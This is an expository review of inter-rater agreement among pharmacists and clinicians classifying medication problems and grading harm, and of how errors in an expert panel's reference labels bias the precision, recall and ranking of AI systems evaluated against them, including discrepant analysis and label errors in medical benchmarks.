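The physician and pharmacist on the first team agreed with each other less than the two teams did. They reviewed 250 patients in all and recorded 118 events. The physician alone noticed 32 of these, the pharmacist alone noticed 28, and both noticed 58, a positive specific agreement of 0.66. Either expert working alone would have missed about a quarter of the events. The true overlap was probably even lower, because these figures leave out any suggestions that the pair rejected when they met.

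Pharmacists can disagree about medication problems even when they use a detailed checklist. In *Pharmacotherapy assessment in chronic kidney disease*, Marquito, Pinheiro and colleagues (2020) tested a list of 44 specific problems. Two pharmacists applied it to the records of 100 patients at a Brazilian clinic, and their overall kappa was 0.45. One problem on the list is metformin use in a patient with kidney function below 30 mL/min. That leaves almost no room for opinion, but kappa for the item was 0.65. Seven patients had the problem, so disagreement over about four records would be enough to produce that figure. Marquito and colleagues blame the clinic's computer system, which scattered information across different fields and kept changing its layout.

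They also asked a kidney specialist to review 30 of the patients without the checklist. The specialist found nine problems that the checklist does not cover, with drugs such as levothyroxine and warfarin, but missed 11 that it does cover, which involved smoking and the stomach drug ranitidine.

### Naming the problem

In most tests of classification systems, someone has already identified the problem and the pharmacists only code it. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared PCNE's classification with PIE, a version of it adapted for Chinese hospitals. PIE adds a severity grade and separates what is wrong with a prescription from where the mistake came from.

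*Validation of an updated French national tool for reporting pharmacist interventions* (Toth, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 60 scenarios. All of them involved medical devices, so the results give little direct evidence about drugs. Six expert pharmacists coded all 60 scenarios. Then 84 people at a congress, mostly pharmacists and trainees, each coded five after five minutes of training. In Singapore, *Validation of a Drug-Related Problem Classification System* (Lim, Yeo and colleagues, 2018) gave 46 cases to 33 pharmacists who worked in nursing homes and similar institutions and had no training in the new system.

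| System | Raters and cases | Kappa for the problem or its cause | Kappa for the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PCNE 9.1** (Li and colleagues) | Clinical pharmacists, 15 cases | 0.46 (problem), 0.56 (cause) | 0.61 |
| **PIE** (Li and colleagues) | Clinical pharmacists, 15 cases | 0.53 (prescription issue), 0.56 (source) | 0.53 |
| **French tool, experts** (Toth and colleagues) | 6 pharmacists, 60 scenarios | 0.63 | 0.77 |
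| **French tool, congress** (Toth and colleagues) | 84 people, 5 of the 60 scenarios each | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| **Singapore long-term care** (Lim and colleagues) | 33 pharmacists, 46 cases | 0.61 | Not part of the system |

With both PCNE and PIE, pharmacists agreed more on questions that cannot be asked about a vignette, such as whether the problem was eventually resolved (kappa 0.71 with PCNE and 0.86 with PIE). Li and colleagues' main argument for PIE is that pharmacists felt able to classify 92% of 1,398 real problems with it, compared with 73% for PCNE. This makes PIE more convenient, but two pharmacists can each feel able to code a problem and still choose different codes, and their choices agreed no better with PIE.

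Agreement also varied widely between categories, which the overall figures do not show. The French experts had a kappa of 0.96 for adverse reactions but only 0.27 for products that were not indicated, the category that would include an unexplained omeprazole prescription. The congress group's kappa for that category was also 0.27. Some raters also chose "drug interaction", although it could not apply to any of the device scenarios. The six experts did this in ten of their 360 codes.

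The Singapore system has 24 subcategories, and the cases covered nearly all of them. Two pharmacists would rarely have chosen the same subcategory by chance, so a kappa of 0.61 means that they agreed in a little over 60% of cases. Lim and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.611 to 0.617, which is so narrow that it can hardly allow for the possibility that a different set of 46 cases might have been easier or harder. They found significantly higher agreement among pharmacists with more than five years' experience (0.627) than among the others (0.602), but the difference amounts to about one case in 40.

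### Grading harm

Clinicians agree much more about harm that has happened than about harm that could have happened. *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events* (Kunac, Reith and colleagues, 2006) describes a study in which a clinical pharmacologist, a newborn specialist and a pharmacist reviewed 701 suspected incidents at a New Zealand hospital. Kappa was 0.73 for whether a drug had injured a child, but 0.20 for potential injuries, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. The second figure is more relevant to medication vignettes, which usually concern potential harm.

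The three reviewers then graded seriousness on a seven-category scale, with kappas between 0.06 and 0.34 for the individual categories. They had practised on test cases and agreed on written guidelines beforehand, but still used the scale differently. One reviewer put 55 events in the category for harm that needs intervention to prevent permanent impairment, while another put three. When Kunac and colleagues reduced the scale to serious or not serious, kappa rose to 0.50. Kappa for whether an event was preventable was 0.37.

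The two Dutch teams reached a kappa of 0.85 on severity, but their task was easier than the one in the French study. They graded harm that had already occurred, using criteria written for each type of event, and the analysis only separated serious harm from anything milder. Raters in the French study judged the clinical impact of a pharmacist's intervention, which usually means estimating what would have happened without it. Kappa was 0.17 among the experts and 0.13 at the congress.

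Agreement on the NCC MERP index, an American council's scheme for grading medication errors, has varied. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports the original test, in which trained professionals, mostly pharmacists, classified 27 errors from incident reports. Kappa was 0.61. The raters found some definitions confusing, and merging five of the categories into two raised kappa to 0.74. When pharmacists and physicians later used the index in everyday practice, on 30 errors found by reviewing charts, kappa was below 0.4. One likely reason is that charts often don't mention the error, while incident reports describe what happened.

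Merging categories usually raises agreement because some disagreements then fall inside a single category. It also discards information, so a panel that only separates serious errors from the rest can't report how well a system finds life-threatening ones.

Averaging grades also makes them more reliable. Dean and Barber (1999) asked judges to score the potential harm of each error from 0 to 10, and found that the mean score needed at least four judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of 0.50 to 0.57 for one judge and 0.67 to 0.73 for the mean of two. So when two members of a tie-breaker panel give an error the same grade, the reliability of that grade is below 0.8.

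Researchers at the University of Bath later tried to improve on this scale. Judges estimate how likely each of five levels of harm is, and these estimates are used to calculate a risk score from 0 to 10. This should help with the metformin error, because a judge can record that lactic acidosis is both very rare and potentially fatal. Thirty doctors, nurses and pharmacists scored 50 errors on both scales. The mean scores on the two scales followed almost the same pattern (R² = 0.99), and both scales needed at least three judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. Most judges preferred the risk score, but separating likelihood from severity did not make the results more reliable.

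Fifteen of the 50 errors had a known outcome, and on both scales the mean scores rose with the harm that occurred, without overlap between the outcome groups. This is some of the best evidence that averaged expert grades reflect real danger as well as shared opinion. Three or four judges may be too few for some sets of cases, because reliability is lower when errors vary less in severity. The Singapore panel, for example, graded 48 of its 91 errors as moderate.

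Professions also differ in how severely they grade. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors: How reliable are the severity ratings*, asked 40 staff at a Manchester hospital to grade nine scenarios on the national reporting scale. Pharmacy technicians had a mean score of 25 and nurses 23.6, while doctors and pharmacists both had 19.4. If these are totals over the nine scenarios, nurses graded each scenario about half a level higher on average than doctors. Ratings also varied widely within each profession, so the identical means for doctors and pharmacists don't show that they agreed on particular errors.

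The same 40 people graded the scenarios again, and individuals often changed their ratings. Panel members may therefore disagree with their own grades from a few weeks earlier as well as with their colleagues' grades.

### What raises agreement

Simply trying harder seems to help a good deal. In *Evaluation of the reliability of the criteria for assessing prescription quality*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 14 pharmacists from a district of Shanghai on three sets of prescriptions, six months apart. The pharmacists applied official Chinese criteria with 28 items. Each unsound prescription contained exactly one mistake, so the researchers could compare the pharmacists' answers with an answer key and with each other.

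| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the answer key** (median kappa) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| **Agreement among the pharmacists** (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| **Answers that matched the key** | 61% | 66% | 81% |

A month before the third set, the pharmacists learned that their results would count in their performance appraisals. The study provided no training between the sets. Tan and colleagues also tried merging criteria described as confusing in earlier reports, but this raised the median kappa only from 0.61 to 0.63 in the first set and not at all in the third. Much of the early disagreement therefore seems to have come from carelessness or half-remembered rules, which the pharmacists could correct once they had a reason to. But there was no comparison group, and the third set may have been easier.

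Formal training can produce very high agreement. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, had three pharmacists look for errors in 35,260 medication orders at an Australian children's hospital. The pharmacists first coded the same records and discussed their differences. They began reviewing orders for the study only once kappa was at least 0.77 for the type of error and 0.76 for its severity. The most experienced pharmacist served as the gold standard. A year later, the lowest kappas were 0.95 for type and 1.0 for severity.

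These figures show that two pharmacists had learned to code as the senior pharmacist did. If she was too strict about some doses, they would have become too strict as well, and kappa would have risen. This matters little for the study's purpose, which was to compare error rates before and after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing, because a constant bias would affect both periods. It matters more in a reference standard, because an AI system that applied a sounder rule than hers would lose marks every time the rule came up.

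In the Dutch study, the first team reviewed the same patients again a year later, and its positive specific agreement with its own earlier work was 0.94. Its agreement with the second team, which had trained in the same method, was 0.79, which suggests that some of a trained team's consistency is specific to that team. Klopotowska and colleagues conclude that a study comparing results over time has to keep the same experts throughout.

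To test whether training makes raters more accurate, researchers need a standard that is independent of the training, such as a set of planted errors. In the Shanghai study, the pharmacists' agreement with the answer key rose along with their agreement with each other, so they were not just converging on a shared habit. That key dealt partly with plain facts, such as a missing signature or diagnosis. No such key exists for whether 2 g of metformin is acceptable at an eGFR of 32. Training can lead a panel to judge questions like that consistently, but it can't show that the judgments are right.

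### Why clinicians disagree

Most of these studies infer the causes of disagreement afterwards, and none measures how much each cause contributes. Disagreement has at least four causes, which need different remedies.

The first is missing information, as with the unexplained omeprazole. The German pharmacists faced this problem with every drug on their lists. In a real hospital someone could call the ward, but in a vignette only the authors can supply what is missing.

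Panel members may also follow different guidelines. In Utah, agreement on specific problems ranged from 73% for high blood pressure, osteoporosis and mental health to 88% for help with quitting smoking. Cox and colleagues point out that blood pressure guidelines conflict and that mental health care relies less on guidelines. A panel can remove this kind of disagreement by choosing a guideline before it starts, as long as the system under test is told which one.

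Clinicians can also agree on the facts and the guideline but set different thresholds for what matters. This explains most of the German pharmacists' extra problems, and probably why the New Zealand reviewer used one category of harm 55 times. A written rule can help, such as counting only problems that would make a pharmacist contact the prescriber. But somebody has to choose the rule, and a stricter one would shorten the reference list without making patients safer.

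Finally, some disagreements come from slips, as when a pharmacist overlooks a laboratory result or forgets an interaction they know well. Slips must explain most of the Brazilian pharmacists' disagreement over metformin, since the checklist had already fixed the rule. They are the easiest cause to deal with, because a second reader will often catch them.

A panel can often find out why its members disagree by showing them each other's reasons before the vote. If the family doctor reads "eGFR is 32" and changes her answer at once, she had missed the result. If she cites the FDA's advice instead, the members disagree about guidelines.

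## What happens to accuracy, precision and recall when the panel is wrong?

Some of a panel's final labels will be wrong, however it settles disagreements, and researchers will score every system against those labels. An invented example, in which we know the correct labels, shows how much these errors can change accuracy, precision and recall.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication orders, of which 200 contain a real problem and 800 are sound. A panel finds 90% of the real problems (sensitivity 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound orders (specificity 0.95).

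| | Real problem | Sound order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel flags** | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| **Panel passes** | 20 | 760 | 780 |

A perfect system flags only the 200 orders with real problems. The panel flagged 180 of these, so the other 20 count as false positives. The 40 orders that the panel flagged by mistake count as misses. The system's apparent recall is therefore 180/220 = 0.82, its precision 180/200 = 0.90, and its accuracy (180 + 760)/1,000 = 0.94.

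Now suppose another system gives the panel's answer on every order, including the 60 that the panel got wrong. It scores 1.00 on accuracy, precision and recall, although it finds only 180 of the 200 real problems and 40 of its 220 flags are false alarms.

| | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect system, as marked** | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| **Perfect system, in truth** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
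| **Copying system, as marked** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Copying system, in truth** | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Scoring the two systems against the panel's labels reverses their ranking. A hospital that trusted the scores would buy the system that misses 20 real problems and interrupts doctors 40 times unnecessarily.

### The general formulas

Real systems also make mistakes. To predict their scores, we need the share of orders with a real problem, *p*, and the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) of both the panel and the system. We also have to assume that the panel and the system err independently. That is, among orders with a real problem, the system is as likely to find those the panel missed as those the panel found. Among sound orders, the system is as likely to flag those the panel passed as those the panel wrongly flagged.

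The system and the panel can both flag an order because it has a real problem and both found it, or because it is sound and both were wrong. As a share of all orders, these matches come to:

Matches = *p* × Se(panel) × Se(system) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp(panel)) × (1 − Sp(system))

Apparent recall divides the matches by everything the panel flagged, and apparent precision divides them by everything the system flagged:

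Apparent recall = matches / [*p* × Se(panel) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp(panel))]

Apparent precision = matches / [*p* × Se(system) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp(system))]

Suppose an average system finds 80% of the real problems and flags 10% of the sound orders. In the hospital above, it flags 160 real problems and 80 sound orders, so its true precision is 0.67. The panel also flags 0.9 × 160 = 144 of those real problems and 0.05 × 80 = 4 of those sound orders. The system's apparent recall is therefore 148/220 = 0.67 instead of 0.80, and its apparent precision is 148/240 = 0.62 instead of 0.67.

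These formulas come from research on diagnostic tests. Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, modelled how a screening test performs against a fallible reference test. They called the apparent sensitivity and specificity "co-positivity" and "co-negativity", names that do not imply that the reference is right. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) published equations for recovering the true values. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the equations again from simple counts of patients and showed that the older ones were equivalent to his. He needed them because a study had evaluated a brain scan for one type of dementia against clinical criteria whose own sensitivity was only 0.83 and specificity 0.95.

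The formulas also show that a flawed panel affects precision and recall differently. When errors are independent, apparent precision in this example can never exceed 0.90, the panel's sensitivity, because the panel misses a tenth of the real problems that any system finds. Apparent recall can reach 1.00, because a system that flagged all 1,000 orders would match all 220 of the panel's flags. More realistically, a system that finds 79% of the real problems and flags 15% of the sound orders has an apparent recall of 0.67. One that finds 80% and flags only 5% scores 0.66, because it matches fewer of the panel's false flags. So even when errors are independent, a system with slightly lower true recall can have higher apparent recall.

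When the panel and the system list problems freely, they are unlikely to invent the same false problem, so the second term of the matches formula is close to zero. Apparent recall is then roughly the system's true recall multiplied by the share of the panel's list that is real. Apparent precision is the system's true precision multiplied by the share of real problems on the panel's list, so an incomplete list makes a system look less precise than it is.

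### Rare problems and common problems

The same panel distorts the scores differently depending on how many orders contain a real problem. The table gives the panel's mistakes per 1,000 orders, with its sensitivity and specificity held fixed.

| Orders with a real problem | Panel misses | Panel invents | Perfect system's apparent recall | Average system's apparent recall (true: 0.80) | Average system's apparent precision (true value in brackets) |
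|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 4 | 48 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 (0.25) |
| **10%** | 10 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 (0.47) |
| **20%** | 20 | 40 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 (0.67) |
| **50%** | 50 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.81 (0.89) |
| **80%** | 80 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.87 (0.97) |

Problems the panel invents distort the scores most when real problems are rare. At 4% prevalence, more than half of the panel's flags are wrong, so even a perfect system appears to miss most of the problems. When real problems are common, the ones the panel misses have their largest effect. At 80%, recall is nearly right, but the average system's precision drops by ten points because the researchers count many of its correct flags as false alarms. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in simulations: apparent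 sensitivity approached its true value as the condition became more common, and apparent specificity did so as the condition became rarer.

Test authors often include far more errors than a ward would produce. Half of Abu-Farha and colleagues' paediatric cases, for example, contained one. When errors are this common, recall is less affected by problems the panel wrongly identifies, but the real errors it misses distort the scores more.

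Panel error also complicates comparisons with real practice. Suppose a hospital tested the average system on vignettes, 50% of which had a problem, and then on its own orders, 10% of which did, with an equally good panel both times. Apparent recall would fall from 0.76 to 0.57, although the system finds 80% of the real problems in both tests. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the AI performs badly with real patients. Apparent precision would fall from 0.81 to 0.45, and most of that drop would be real, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when fewer orders have problems.

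However, the panel might perform differently in the two settings. Members who know that half of the cases contain an error may look harder and accept weaker objections than they would on a ward, which would raise their sensitivity and lower their specificity.

### When the system shares the panel's mistakes

Language models and clinicians often don't make errors independently. Panel members and models may rely on the same guidelines, so an outdated dose limit will mislead both. Models also learn medicine largely from text written by people with the same training as the panel. If pharmacists rarely write about a drug interaction, a model has had little chance to learn it, and the pharmacists on the panel may not know it either. The panel and the model also read the same vignette, so if it omits a patient's past bleeding ulcer, neither can take it into account.

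A system scores higher when it makes the same mistakes as the panel. Suppose the average system misses all 20 real problems that the panel missed and flags all 40 that the panel invented. It still finds 160 real problems and makes 80 false alarms in total, so its actual performance hasn't changed.

| Average system | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In truth** | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
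| **As marked, independent errors** | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| **As marked, all of the panel's errors shared** | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Even a partial overlap in errors can make a new test look more sensitive than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test finds half of the infected patients and never wrongly diagnoses a healthy one. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if the two tests err independently. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 in infected patients, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, because the new test also finds most of the infections that the reference finds.

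Correlated errors do not always inflate a test's score, though. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, considered a test and a reference with moderately correlated errors, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The test's apparent sensitivity is too high when the disease is common but too low when it is rare. When the disease is rare, most of the reference's positive results are false, and the test repeats only some of them.

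Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes an extreme case in which a classifier does no better than a coin toss. The reference labels are wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier makes the same mistake in all of them. If half the cases are positive, the classifier's apparent recall and precision are both 0.80, although the true values are 0.50.

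A real example comes from dentistry, where Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image as the AI, or the source was unclear. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against dentists who read the same images, but 47.9% against a separate three-dimensional scan. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, but ordinary dental X-rays miss many of these lesions, and neither a dentist nor a program can report a lesion the image doesn't show. Alkhattab and Bokhary add that a study with labels from the same images can't show whether its sensitivity figure is too high or too low, because that depends on how far the AI's errors overlap with the readers' errors.

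The overlap may be greater when another AI system sets the labels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones. A better model loses marks whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, as the perfect system did in the 1,000 orders.

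A system can also learn a reference standard's mistakes if developers train it on the same kind of labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model to calculate medical risk scores, one on a benchmark's original labels and the other on corrected ones. On 50 disputed cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the copy trained on the original labels was right 38% of the time, and the copy trained on the corrected labels was right 52% of the time.

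### Label errors in medical benchmarks

Ye and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many of those original labels were wrong. In the benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, models read a written case and calculate a score, such as the patient's risk of bleeding. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts and scripts to do the sums. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the question called for a correction that applies only to high blood sugar, but the patient's was low.

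The team had five copies of a newer model recalculate the answer to each of the 1,047 test questions without seeing the original label. At least 27% of the original labels appeared to be wrong or to belong to questions that couldn't be answered from the case. Leading models scored between 62% and 69% on the original labels and 16 to 23 points higher on the corrected ones. Three physicians reviewed 50 of the cases on which the two sets of labels differed most. They agreed with 37 of the new labels and only ten of the old ones, so even the corrected labels were often wrong on these cases. Some of the models' gain could also come from mistakes they share with the model that recalculated the answers.

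We can infer little about expert panels from that error rate, because no panel wrote the labels. Medical licensing exams are a closer comparison, since experts write both the questions and the answers. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a team working on Google's Med-Gemini models found wrong labels, missing information and ambiguous questions in MedQA, a popular set of questions from the US exam. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Each clinician matched the key 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither of two clinicians matched it. The key may still be right on some of those 97, because the questions were unusually hard and the clinicians had read GPT-4's argument for its answer, which may have persuaded them.

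Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, examined 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. All twelve models in their main comparison missed 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. In such cases the key may be wrong, or the models may share a mistake. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. It also flagged the key for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models gave different answers. The flagged questions make up 4% of the total, but the audit covered only the most suspicious questions, and the auditor was itself a language model that could share the other models' mistakes.

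Of the two groups of doubtful questions, those that every model misses lower all the scores equally and can't change the models' order. In the other group, which divides the leading models, a wrong key takes a mark from one model and gives it to another. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 doubtful questions, the order of the twelve models stayed the same. They still advise caution about small gaps, since the top four models were within one point of each other on MedQA. They also cite research on general machine-learning test sets, where at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average and a few percent more could reverse the order of two models.

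Physicians' marking schemes for free-text answers have flaws too. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied criteria that give full marks for doing "at least one of" several things. When they split these into separate items and marked the same answers again, scores on the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 points. Splitting every combined criterion, including those that required "all of" several things, lowered overall scores by at most 2.9 points and did not change the ranking of six models. The shift shows how much a score depends on such choices, but it doesn't show that the physicians were wrong, because they may have intended the original rule.

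Label errors may also run mostly in one direction. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model labelled patients with diagnoses from their records. A human annotator checked 186 positive labels that rested on symptoms alone and changed 118 to negative. A medication panel that counted every drug without a recorded indication as an error would have a similar bias and make systems that require stronger evidence look less sensitive.

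Label errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose 3% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, and the systems' errors are independent of the label errors. A system that is truly right 70% of the time disagrees with the labels on 31% of questions, and the label is wrong in about one in 15 of those disagreements. A system that is right 98% of the time disagrees on only 5%, and the label is wrong in three out of five. This may help explain why estimates of how often the label is at fault vary so much. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of Spanish health exams, a model judge attributed only 12 of 253 wrong answers to a faulty question or key, and many of the 253 came from weaker models.

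### Which claims survive a flawed panel

Large differences in accuracy between systems usually remain visible despite the panel's errors. In the 1,000-order example, the panel labels 60 orders wrongly, and each wrong label can change a system's mark only on that order, so a system's apparent accuracy can be at most six percentage points from its true accuracy. For two equally accurate systems to appear 12 points apart, one would have to repeat all of the panel's mistakes and the other none of them. If the gap is wider than 12 points, twice the panel's error rate, the system with the higher score is more accurate on those orders, however the errors are correlated. This threshold does not account for chance differences between one set of cases and another.

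By this reasoning, the 35-point gap between Gemini Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Singapore study is probably too large for panel errors to explain. The gap equals about 32 of the panel's 91 problems, so about a third of the list would have to be wrong in Claude's favour, unless Gemini Flash found many real problems that both Claude and the panel missed.

The five-point difference between Claude and the pharmacists working alone is much less secure, because four or five wrong labels could account for it. The comparison also probably favours the pharmacists, even though both were marked against the same list. The pharmacists had the hospital's own guidelines, so they probably shared more of the panel's habits than Claude did, which would raise their scores even where those habits were wrong. A comparison is fair only if both sides share the panel's mistakes to about the same degree, which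 is more plausible for two language models than for a model and a pharmacist.

Claims that a system has reached "expert level" are hardest to defend when its score is close to what a perfect system would get. In the example, the perfect system flagged 200 orders, 180 of which the panel had also flagged. Another system could get the same scores by flagging 150 orders that the panel had flagged correctly, 30 that the panel had flagged wrongly and 20 problem-free orders that the panel had not flagged. Its true recall and precision would both be 0.75, but researchers who had only the panel's labels could not tell it from the perfect system.

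A system that scores above that point must have repeated some of the panel's mistakes, because a perfect system would disagree with the panel on 60 orders. If a developer reports an accuracy of 0.97 against these labels, the system has given the panel's wrong answer on at least 30 orders.

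## Is an unmatched flag an AI error or a problem the panel missed?

A system loses precision whenever it reports a real problem that the panel overlooked. It can also lose marks for a problem on the panel's list if the marking rule is too strict to allow for differences in how the problem is described.

Suppose the panel leaves the 78-year-old woman's omeprazole off its list, and a system advises asking the prescriber whether she still needs it. That advice counts as a false positive. The panel may have decided that the note had left out the reason for the drug, thought the query too minor to list, or not noticed the drug. Advice to stop the omeprazole at once would also count as one false positive, although it could harm a patient who once had a bleeding ulcer.

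Now suppose the panel did list the omeprazole, with "stop the drug" as the remedy. If the marking rule requires an acceptable action, as the later Singapore rule did, a marker may reject the system's suggestion to ask the prescriber first. The system's flag then counts as a false positive, and the panel's entry counts as a miss. A system that reported exactly the woman's three problems would have a precision and recall of 1.00 under a lenient rule, but 0.67 under this one if the marker rejected that suggestion.

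### A second look at the unmatched flags

Experts can review the unmatched flags to decide which are real problems. Suppose the reference list has 90 problems and a system raises 100 flags, of which 54 match. Its precision is 54/100 = 0.54 and its recall is 54/90 = 0.60. Reviewers then examine the other 46 flags, uphold 20 as real problems and add them to the list. Precision rises to 74/100 = 0.74 and recall to 74/110 = 0.67, although the system's answers haven't changed.

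If the panel really did miss those 20 problems, the new precision is probably closer to the truth. The new recall may not be, because the longer list still omits any problem that both the panel and the system missed. If there are 15 of those, recall is 74/125 = 0.59, slightly below its original value.

The comparison with anyone else who took the test also becomes unfair. Suppose a pharmacist raised 80 flags on the same vignettes, and 48 matched the original list. If reviewers also checked the 32 unmatched flags, they would uphold 16, none of which the system had raised. For simplicity, suppose also that the pharmacist raised none of the system's 20.

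| | System's precision | System's recall | Pharmacist's precision | Pharmacist's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original list (90 problems)** | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| **Only the system's flags reviewed (110)** | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| **Both sets of flags reviewed (126)** | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

If reviewers check only the system's flags, the pharmacist goes from being more precise than the system to being much less precise. The pharmacist's recall also falls, because the list now contains 20 more problems that the pharmacist did not report. If reviewers check both sets of flags in the same way, the pharmacist is again more precise.

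The reviewers also need to know whether a flag counts as correct if the problem is real but minor. In the German care-home study, including the problems that the experts called minor would raise the pharmacists' precision from 55% to 97%.

### Discrepant analysis

Laboratory researchers have long used a similar procedure called discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an established one, re-examine only the samples on which the two disagree, and rescore the new test using the corrected results. For a medication test, this would mean reviewing the system's 46 unmatched flags and the 36 listed problems it did not report, some of which the reviewers might remove from the list.

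Hadgu criticized discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996, and Miller followed in 1998 with a paper subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right". *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating tests without a gold standard, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because of this bias.

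FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows how the bias arises in an example with 220 patients. A new test and an established test agree on 211 of them. A definitive test is then used on the other nine, and its result matches the new test's on eight. The usual practice is to correct those eight results and assume that the 211 agreed results are right. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211, including six patients whose disease both missed.

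| New test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored against the established test** | 40/44 = 90.9% | 171/176 = 97.2% |
| **After discrepant analysis** | 45/46 = 97.8% | 174/174 = 100% |
| **In truth** | 44/51 = 86.3% | 168/169 = 99.4% |

The second look moved the estimated sensitivity further from the truth, because it could correct the established test's errors only where they had counted against the new test, and nobody rechecked the cases where both tests had missed the disease.

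A higher score after this second review is not evidence that the system was right, because the procedure can only raise scores or leave them unchanged, however poor the reviewers are. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the medication example, settling the 46 unmatched flags by coin flip would make about 23 of them count as correct and raise precision to 0.77, above the 0.74 that careful reviewers produced.

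The remedy is to re-examine some of the agreed cases as well. In the 220-patient example, researchers could apply the definitive test to all nine disagreements, all 40 patients whom both tests called positive, and a random third of the 171 whom both called negative. On average, that third would include two of the six missed patients. Multiplying by three gives the correct estimate of six missed patients and a sensitivity of 44/51 (86%). If the sample included only one of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 92%, and if it included three, 81%, so a small sample leaves considerable uncertainty.

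Laboratories still handle discrepant samples differently. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports an investigation of these samples but leaves the original performance figures unchanged, the approach the FDA prefers. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers retested only the discordant samples for four viruses, then used the majority of the three results as a new comparator. One of the three results came from the assay under evaluation, so the assay was scored partly against its own result.

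### Medical students against GPT-4o

Some conclusions still hold when reviewers examine only the disagreements. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on deprescribing, which means stopping drugs whose risks outweigh their benefits. The data covered 626 oral medications taken by 92 patients aged 65 or over who had come to an American emergency department. For each drug, GPT-4o first decided whether any of 81 published criteria for stopping drugs was relevant. It then decided whether the criterion applied to the patient, meaning the drug should be stopped.

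Medical students and GPT-4o answered the same questions and differed on 126 drugs. Two emergency physicians first checked that they agreed well with each other (kappas of 0.80 and 0.75 for the two steps), then decided which answer was right for those drugs, but nobody checked the other 500.

Among the 126, the physicians judged GPT-4o's answer to the first question correct for 80.1% and the students' for 59.5%. The figures total more than 100% because some disputes concerned only the second question. On that question, GPT-4o did worse than the students, but not significantly so in statistical terms. It often recommended stopping a drug without the information the criterion required. For example, it advised stopping a thiazide, a drug for high blood pressure, without having the patient's current sodium or potassium levels.

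The 500 unchecked drugs don't affect the students' disadvantage on the first question, because where the students and GPT-4o gave the same answer, both were right or both were wrong. The comparison does depend on the physicians having judged impartially, and they must have known at some stage which answers were GPT-4o's, since they also classified its errors.

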